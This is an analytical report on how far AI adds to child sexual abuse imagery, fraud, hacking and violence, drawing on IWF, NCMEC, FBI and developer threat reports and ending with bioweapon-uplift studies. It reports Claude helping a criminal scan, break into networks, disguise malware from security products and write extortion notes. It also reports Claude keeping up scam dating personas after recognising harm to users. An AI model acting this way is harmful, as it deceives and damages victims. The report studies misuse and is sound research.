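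IWF analysts assess suspected material against UK law. Members of the public report some of it, and the analysts find the rest by searching. One report can lead to many files, so the IWF counts reports and files separately. The main count includes an AI image only if it could pass for a photograph. The analysts put another 82 AI items from 2025, such as cartoons, in a separate legal category.

US law requires a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its services to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which also takes reports from the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year. More than 99 percent came from companies, and five companies sent over three-quarters of the total.

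These reports record suspicions, and the same picture can be reported many times. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC has identified only about 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM, partly because somebody has to work out who each child is.

The number of reports can also rise without any increase in abuse. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to a 2024 law that required companies to report it for the first time.

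### The IWF's record year

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, which its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) describes as a 14 percent increase on 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 files for the two years, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of stills therefore fell by about a third in 2025.

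| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154 percent |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14 percent |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| AI still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |

A campaigner could cite the third row and a sceptic the fourth, since both figures are correctly quoted from the IWF. The most likely explanation for the difference is that offenders moved from still images to video when developers released several open-weight video models in 2025. IWF analysts say they have seen this shift, although the IWF does not record it. The IWF also acknowledges that its totals depend on where its analysts look.

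Sixty-five percent of AI videos fell in the gravest legal category, compared with 43 percent of other videos, and the IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to make more violent material. That may well be right, but a few prolific offenders with extreme tastes could account for part of the difference. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some makers produce large sets of images showing the same child. If the same is true of videos, a small number of people could have made many of the most severe ones.

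The pattern for still images is less clear. AI images were more likely than other images to fall into the most severe category (23 percent versus 15 percent), but also into the least severe (64 percent versus 50 percent), which covers nudity and sexual posing.

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). This figure covers only still images, so it is not comparable with the 8,029 files from 2025. The increase is larger when measured against 2025 because that was a low year for stills. Analysts found AI images in 2026 at nearly three times the 2025 rate, but less than twice the 2024 rate.

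### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

NCMEC's figures for AI are much larger and harder to interpret. Its CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it was collecting to train AI models. It used hash matching, which finds known images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those in a database. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, quotes Amazon as saying that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The matched pictures showed real abuse and were connected to AI only because they were in data collected for training.

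Many of the matches were probably wrong as well. Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said nobody could act on the reports because they contained almost nothing about where the material came from. Amazon replied that it did not have that information. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, but NCMEC still criticised it publicly.

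Without Amazon's reports, more than 400,000 remain. Childlight, a research institute at the University of Edinburgh, compared that number with the total for 2023:

(400,000 − 4,700) ÷ 4,700 ≈ 84.11, or a rise of 8,411 percent

Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) wrongly describes this as a "rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". Many of the reports do not concern AI-generated CSAM. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) has a sensational headline, but its term "AI-linked" is more accurate.

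Something similar had happened a year earlier. Childlight's index cited a rise in reports from 4,700 to 67,000, and the Christian Institute's *AI child abuse content soars over 1,300 per cent across the globe* described it as a 1,325 percent increase in the material itself.

Childlight has also warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic images, altered pictures of real children, and mixtures of the two.

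NCMEC divides the 400,000 reports as follows.

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no written prompt included | More than 145,000 |
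| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Reports with too little detail to show what AI was used for | More than 200,000 |

These numbers add up to about 397,000, which is close enough to the total given that each is a rounded minimum. In an earlier version of the breakdown, NCMEC put the unexplained reports at 133,000, so the parts added up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the total.

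Only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly concern people who made or had AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's annual report uses the figure 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. That total matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows, so most of it is the 145,000 reports about existing CSAM files.

In those 145,000 cases, "no written prompt included" could mean that the user wrote no prompt or that the company left it out of the report. Either way, somebody apparently gave an AI tool a file of suspected abuse, which is serious. But the tool may have refused to alter the file, so the report does not show that a new image exists.

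The apparent growth since 2023 depends heavily on whether the later figure is 7,000 or 182,000. Even if all 4,700 reports in 2023 concerned people making or possessing AI-generated CSAM, 7,000 would be an increase of about 50 percent, while 182,000 would be nearly 39 times as many. The 200,000 unexplained reports could raise either figure.

### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Much of the confusion comes from the form that companies fill in. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who has studied how companies report AI-generated CSAM, explained in her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form had a single box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC's instructions said that ticking it meant a file was believed to contain AI-generated content. Companies also ticked it for real abuse images in training data, written requests for CSAM, and attempts to upload known CSAM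 to an AI tool.

The public had already mistaken AI-related reports for reports of AI-generated CSAM. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. At least 78 percent of those reports involved no AI-generated CSAM, since that was true of the 380,000 sent by Amazon. The press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated CSAM was spreading at an alarming rate. Pfefferkorn wanted NCMEC to correct the mistake and redesign its reporting form so that companies could state how AI was involved.

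NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising its reporting system, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports. But it pointed out that companies decide what to report, so a better form would help only if they filled it in properly. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint.

NCMEC is right about the limits of a form, but it could have explained its totals sooner. Pfefferkorn notes that an NCMEC blog post in autumn 2025 called the increase alarming without breaking it down. NCMEC has since published the breakdown. It has also named companies, including Amazon AI Services and xAI, most of whose reports lacked enough information to show where an offence took place. It says both of these companies improved in early 2026.

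AI-related reports to the CyberTipline have increased greatly, but nobody knows how much AI-generated CSAM they involved. Leaving Amazon out, the CyberTipline received about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 for all of 2024, and about 400,000 over the whole of 2025. Pfefferkorn therefore went too far when she wrote that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM". She relied partly on McNulty's comment that companies other than Amazon had sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with 400,000 reports unless McNulty was talking only about training data.

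### Growth and share

Several sources that find AI sexual abuse in different ways all show it growing. The IWF's analysts are finding more AI images and far more videos than in 2024, and companies other than Amazon are sending NCMEC more AI-related reports. British children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. The Report Remove service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. According to ESCB, an English safeguarding board, 268 reports involving suspected fakes had led to confirmed CSAM by the end of June.

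At least some of these increases are probably real, although they could share a cause other than growing abuse. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Childlight report, suggests that analysts may be labelling more material as AI-generated partly because they have become better at recognising it.

AI-generated material is still a small part of the CSAM that people find. Of about 311,600 reports the IWF confirmed in 2025, 491 (about one in 630) contained realistic AI material. The share was larger among illegal still images, at 1 percent of 449,298, because one report often leads to many files. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) calls the proportion "comparatively small".

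NCMEC's files suggest a similar share. Its staff identified 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, and they labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. The AI share of labelled files over the three years therefore cannot have been much above 1 percent.

Both organisations probably miss some AI material. IWF analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their glossy look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs, and they may be counting some of these as real. Hash matching, which companies use widely, finds only images that are already in a database, so it misses newly generated ones. Private collections are also missing unless someone discovers them.

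So AI-generated CSAM could easily be several times more common than these figures suggest. But it would have to be about 50 times more common to make up a third of the images the IWF finds.

### Abuse that nobody reports

Surveys can reveal abuse that victims never reported. Stevenson and colleagues combined surveys from around the world that used nationally or regionally representative samples. They estimate that 6.7 percent of children experienced online solicitation in the past year, and that 26.6 percent experience it before turning 18.

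The estimates of solicitation include unwanted sexual questions from other children and, in some surveys, messages that may have gone to many people at once. They therefore don't measure how many children adults have groomed.

The surveys also provide little information about AI. They cover five types of online abuse, none of which separates fabricated images from real ones. The newest studies appeared by the end of 2024, too early to capture the effect of tools such as Grok's image editing. The surveys are mainly useful here as a baseline. If researchers repeated them with a question about fabricated images, they could measure how common nudification is and whether it is growing. The surveys would still miss victims who do not know that such images of them exist.

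The surveys do show that much online abuse goes unreported. *Uncovering the true scale of online child sexual abuse in Scotland* (O'Neill, 2026) cites a Childlight estimate that 90,000 Scottish children, nearly 12 percent, were solicited online in a single year. NCMEC received about 5,700 reports directly from victims worldwide in 2025. The two figures measure different things, and a Scottish child is more likely to tell a parent or the police than an American organisation, but these differences don't fully explain such a large gap.

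Nobody can use this gap to estimate how much AI-enabled abuse goes unreported. A girl whose classmates are passing round a fake picture may be more likely to seek help than a child who receives one crude message, because the picture keeps circulating, or less likely, because she is ashamed or expects the school not to believe her. Many countries also have no good survey to start from. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) reports that only 22 of the 103 countries and territories in Childlight's latest index had representative surveys covering abuse both online and in person.

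The IWF and NCMEC deal with the abuse of children, so their counts leave out adults, including the women who are the usual targets of nudification. The estimates of Grok's output include these women but count images rather than people. Users may have made hundreds of images of one celebrity, so three million images could mean far fewer than three million victims.

### Whether synthetic material adds to other abuse

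Even a perfect count of AI images would not show how much abuse AI has added, because some offenders would have done similar harm without it. The amount added probably differs between kinds of abuse.

The amount of sexual abuse AI has added is least certain for images of children who do not exist. If offenders were using these images instead of recordings of real abuse, demand for the recordings should fall, but there is no sign of that so far. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) calls 2025 the worst year on record for the online CSAM its analysts found. This is weak evidence against substitution, because AI images make up only 1 percent of the stills and could replace some real ones without visibly changing the total. The total also depends on how hard analysts search.

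The evidence that synthetic images lead to more abuse is not much better. Helen Rance of Britain's National Crime Agency said in the IWF's March 2026 announcement that AI-generated CSAM "fuels and escalates offending". She added that British police arrest nearly 1,000 people and protect more than 1,200 children every month over online sexual abuse. Those figures cover all online sexual abuse, so they do not show how many suspects had used AI or whether it influenced them. A convincing study would have to follow similar people over time and compare those who used synthetic material with those who did not. This would be very hard because, in many countries, participants who used it would be admitting to a crime.

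Sextortion for money grew fast in 2025, but AI seems to explain only part of the growth. NCMEC received about 50,000 reports that year, an average of 137 a day and 37 percent more than the year before. If fabricated images still featured in 11 percent of cases, as in the 2024 figures, that would be about 5,500 reports. Without AI, some of those blackmailers would have threatened the same child in another way. Blackmailers still usually pose as somebody else on social media and persuade a teenage boy to send a real picture.

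When offenders use old abuse images to generate new ones, they add to the suffering of people who are already victims. The number of victims may stay the same, so a count of victims would miss this harm. A count of images would exaggerate it, because a thousand new images of one survivor are not a thousand times as bad as one.

AI has most clearly created new victims through nudification. Most schoolchildren could not have forged a convincing nude picture of a classmate with ordinary editing software, and few would have taken the trouble. Without AI, the 20 girls in the Spanish case would probably not have become victims of this kind of abuse. But these figures may measure nudification worse than any other abuse, because the pictures often pass between phones in a single school, where IWF analysts and companies' scanning software are unlikely to see them.

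## How much AI adds to fraud, hacking and violence by individuals

Fraud, hacking and violence were common long before AI, unlike the nudification of classmates, so it is harder to establish how much AI has added to them. Victims rarely know how the offender committed the crime, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without AI.

### Fraud

The best count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects complaints from the public about online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints, which involved losses of $893 million. As shares of the total, that is

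22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 ≈ 2.2 percent of complaints

$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3 percent of losses

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it contains any reference to AI, so the label does not mean that investigators found that AI was used.

The count may be too low because many victims cannot tell whether AI was used. Someone who sends money to a lover they met online cannot know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI points out that victims of investment fraud lost more than $8 billion, while those who mentioned AI lost $632 million. It concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

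Comparing different crimes is more informative, because victims see more of the offender's methods in some than in others.

| Crime | Complaints in 2025 | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0 percent |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5 percent |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7 percent |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0 percent |
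| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5 percent |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4 percent |

These shares are rough, since the FBI's breakdown by crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. Still, AI would be hard to notice in the two crimes with the lowest shares. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, and an employee who receives a well-written email has no reason to suspect a chatbot. Ransomware locks a computer until the owner pays, and the owner can't tell from the locked screen whether the program was written with AI. A stalking victim who receives a fabricated picture of herself is much more likely to mention AI.

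The count can also overstate how much AI adds to fraud. Under the FBI's definition, it would include a man who lost his savings to a fake fund that promised to trade with AI, even if the fraudsters used no AI themselves. Fraudsters who did use AI might have taken the same money without it.

Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, makes up a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. Within investment fraud, people who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 on average, and the others lost about $117,000. AI may not be the cause of even this difference of about a quarter, since people who lose more may write fuller complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

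Total losses also did not obviously jump when chatbots arrived. Losses reported to IC3 rose by about 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. Since then they have risen by between 21 and 33 percent a year. This is a weak test, because the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth, and AI may have sustained growth that would otherwise have faded. But even if AI had been decisive in every case, the $893 million would explain only about a fifth of the roughly $4.3 billion rise in losses in 2025. The 2025 report is also the first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million.

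AI companies can see evidence of fraud that victims cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep talking. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

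The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours would write 480 a day, so the studio would have needed roughly 350 people to match that output.

Criminals found such people before AI. The FBI notes that gangs in Southeast Asia use trafficking victims as forced labour to run investment scams. So AI greatly reduced the labour needed for a kind of deception that was already possible. The studio still paid real people to make video calls and appear in about a quarter of the profiles. A fraudster who works alone may gain more from AI than a studio does, since the studio could have hired staff and the individual probably could not.

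### Hacking and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August of that year, describes one criminal who targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health services, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs on the user's computer. Claude worked on every stage of the crime:

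1. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses.
2. During the break-ins, it helped to collect passwords and move from one machine to another.
3. It altered malicious software so that security products would miss it.
4. It copied and sorted the stolen data, which included patients' details and bank account numbers.
5. It analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote a note with threats specific to that victim.

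The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, but did not lock anyone's files. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic does not report whether anybody paid.

Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Its more modest claim, that such attacks would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out by hand, has better support. The criminal had given Claude a file of preferred techniques and tools, which suggests they already knew how to break into a network. AI seems to have made up for a lack of accomplices more than a lack of skill.

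North Korean workers in the same report got remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. They worked for a state, but evidence of this kind of dependence would also show what AI adds for an individual.

By September 2026 Anthropic was trying to assess directly how much AI helped offenders, by looking at how it changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its latest report describes a French-speaking "hacktivist" (someone who hacks for political reasons) who, acting alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations and broke into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions.

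The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of entries from older leaks, including national health identifiers. It was available on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The search engine may be more dangerous to those people than the original thefts, because a stalker or an angry opponent needs no technical skill to use it. Anthropic does not report that anyone has been physically harmed as a result.

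This looks like substantial uplift, but two of Anthropic's general statements don't fit its own evidence well. It says that campaigns like this one would have needed many skilled operators "even just a year ago", but its August 2025 report described one person doing something similar. It also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, but the hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Finding such flaws usually takes a specialist, so if Claude found this one, that would be better evidence of uplift than the number of victims. Anthropic says only that the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the attack.

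Anthropic's more cautious conclusion is that AI reduces the work an attack takes. Most of the attacks relied on stolen passwords, known flaws and deceptive emails, as they would have ten years ago. AI now does much of the work of finding targets, writing tools and sorting stolen data, so one person can handle dozens of victims at once. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a human directed every step, so the amount of work AI did is a poor guide to the damage.

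None of this measures uplift in the sense Vaccaro and colleagues propose, because there is no comparison group. Researchers could create one by having volunteers attack a practice network, but the results would apply less well to criminals, who have more time, can buy stolen passwords, and differ in how much they already know.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it selected its cases, which "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Readers therefore cannot tell how many such hackers there are, or how many others sought Claude's help without success. Any developer that publishes its own cases has to make a similar selection and has an interest in appearing vigilant, though some of what Anthropic published is unflattering, such as Claude's conduct on the dating apps. A developer's cases also leave out most offenders who use a rival's service or an open-weight model.

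Only 60 of the FBI's 3,963 complaints about data breaches at organisations, or 1.5 percent, mention AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's cases, because a clinic can discover that its records were stolen without learning whether AI wrote the code that took them. Together, the two sources show that AI can do most of the work in a serious hacking campaign, but not how often it does. Police could help fill this gap by recording whether hackers whose computers they seize used AI, and for which steps.

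### Violence and the decision to alert police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before killing herself, according to DW, the German broadcaster. Police said about 25 other people were injured, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

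OpenAI had detected her account eight months earlier, in June 2025. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then banned it for breaking the company's rules (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers also considered telling the police, but did not because they had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

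OpenAI said it had considered contacting the Canadian authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter but decided that her activity fell below its threshold, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, it discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

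The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company learned there was reason to worry about her. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI's statements show that she broke its rules on violence when she used ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT told her or whether it affected the attack. Press reports since September have made much more serious allegations about the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine article that first made them does not describe its sources. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026),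 and the conversations may become evidence in them.

OpenAI has confirmed only that it missed a warning, which is a different failure from helping an attacker. When a person writes violent plans to a hosted chatbot instead of in a paper diary, the operator can intervene, but only if it has a sensible rule for when to act.

CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explained that OpenAI had told users before the shooting that staff might review threats of serious harm to others and, in extreme cases, refer them to the police. Under the looser standard described in O'Leary's letter, reviewers can refer an account even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under these criteria if the company discovered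 it today.

According to the letter, this work with experts began "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed at least some of its criteria before the attack. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, but O'Leary does not say whether it did.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, and a small number of cases get a more detailed investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. The attack came eight months after the ban, which does not fit the word "imminent" well, so OpenAI must either be using the word loosely or relying on its reviewers to make exceptions. OpenAI does not say how many people it refers to the police, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the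 rule works.

The main objection to referring more people to the police is privacy. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a dilemma between public safety and protecting individuals from surveillance by companies and governments. People tell chatbots about anger, illness and fantasies that they would not mention to a neighbour, and some of what they write is material for a novel. If they expect the police to visit, they may stop talking to anyone or move to an open-weight model.

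A made-up example shows how large the problem could be. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose there are 500 million, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack, and that the software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 of the rest:

500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000 people flagged by mistake

Only about one flagged person in 560 would be dangerous. If human reviewers cleared 99 percent of the harmless people and kept all 90 dangerous ones, the police would still receive the names of 500 harmless people. Some of them would be frightened or mentally ill, and a visit from an armed officer could make things worse.

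The case for accepting 500 mistaken referrals to get 90 correct ones depends partly on how the police respond, since a quiet conversation with a family does much less harm than a raid. It also depends on how often a referral prevents an attack, which nobody knows for chatbots. We also don't know whether a call in June 2025 would have saved the people in Tumbler Ridge. Privacy concerns strongly support narrow criteria and published figures, but they are a weak reason never to call the police. OpenAI's staff had already read enough of this user's conversations to ban her, so much of the intrusion had taken place before they decided whether to call.

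There is even less evidence on stalking and threats. The FBI does not say what AI did in the 763 complaints of harassment or stalking that mention it, or in another 95 about threats of violence. These complaints could involve anything from a fabricated photograph to a victim's guess that AI wrote a message.

### Telling a crime AI made possible from one it accompanied

Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a threatening letter has used AI in a crime that would have happened anyway. AI makes a crime possible when it carries out a necessary step that the offender could not have done otherwise, such as writing a program.

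Many of the frauds and hacks fall between those cases, because the offender could have committed the crime without AI but would not have bothered. Anthropic observes that AI lowers the cost of an attack but barely changes the likely payoff, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become attractive.

Suppose a hacker who values their time at $50 an hour needs 40 hours to break into a small clinic, and such attacks bring in $1,500 on average. The attack takes $2,000 worth of time, so the hacker would lose $500 on average. If AI cuts the work to four hours and costs $100 to run, the attack costs $300 in total and makes an average profit of $1,200. The clinic is then a victim because of AI, even though the hacker has learned nothing new and the method may be 20 years old. Tests that measure only whether AI gives people new abilities would miss this effect.

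To decide how much of a crime to attribute to AI, investigators would need to know not only the offender's skill but also how many people the offender attacked before using AI, and whether the later victims were smaller or poorer than the earlier ones. The 17 organisations in the August 2025 case probably include some that a lone criminal would have left alone without AI, though Anthropic gives no record of the criminal's earlier attacks. In the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and the police have confirmed only that AI accompanied the crime. The shooter's conversations with the AI could show more if a court makes them public.

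## What one person could do with much more capable AI

Criminals already use AI to attack dozens of organisations or deceive thousands of people at once. A much more capable system might help one person kill millions. Whether that would be a more extreme form of the same danger depends on what stops people from killing on that scale now. If some people are willing but lack the skill, an AI that supplied it could make a few of them a danger to everybody.

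### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or because of delusions. He thinks we were lucky that bombs are hard to make.

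Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. At present, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, so the hypothesis includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction.

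The easier a technology is to use, the less destruction each use must cause to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years.

The total harm from nudification, like that from mass murder, depends on how many people are able to do it, what share of them are willing, and how much harm each act does. But different people are willing to commit the two crimes. Bostrom separates acts that only someone with very unusual values would commit from acts that people commit for ordinary motives such as money and status, and most crimes committed with AI have ordinary motives. A boy who nudifies a classmate's photograph is not for that reason closer to wanting to start a plague, and a better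 AI would not make him want to.

In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison in the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and Bostrom notes that it had also sought nuclear and biological weapons. Better AI would matter far more in the hands of such a group than in those of most criminals.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is moving the world towards anything like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

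### One person in ten million

Hendrycks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI and biology. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They consider the risk of an engineered pandemic proportional to that number, so if AI multiplied the number by 100, the risk would also be 100 times higher.

Suppose that one person in ten million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon if they could make one. The expected number of attempts is

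people able to do it × share who would try

| People able to make the weapon | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.3 percent |
| 3 million | 0.3 | 26 percent |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 billion | 100 | Almost certain |

The share of capable people who would be willing to try is a guess, and the expected number of attempts is proportional to it. If the share is one in a billion, 100 million capable people would make an average of 0.1 attempts, not ten. The period also matters, because ten attempts in a year would be much more dangerous than ten in 50 years.

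The table is also based on the assumption that capable people are as likely to be murderous as anyone else. Teachers and colleagues have observed today's experts for years, and these experts have careers to lose, so they may be less dangerous than average. People who gained the ability from a chatbot would not have been through any of that. On the other hand, someone set on mass murder might study biology for that purpose.

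An attempt can also fail. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 would give 63 percent.

Claims about what one person could do with much more capable AI depend mostly on the assumption that access to AI amounts to ability. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says terrorists are less likely than governments and large companies to have AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, but that they might steal such a model, get round its safeguards or use an open-weight one. Even then, they would still have to do the laboratory work.

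Forecasters expect risk to rise with ability, but less than proportionally. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when the forecasters imagined that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at the main laboratory tasks. A proportional increase would have raised it to 1.5 percent.

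The likely reason is that the 0.3 percent includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, which would not increase much if novices improved. The figures would fit if novices accounted for a third of the original risk:

0.2 + (5 × 0.1) = 0.7 percent

So Hendrycks and colleagues could be right about novices and still overstate how fast the total risk would grow.

### Whether AI helps novices in biology

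The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

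Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

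The forecasters had expected much higher success rates, with a median prediction of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but the models could still have had a smaller effect.

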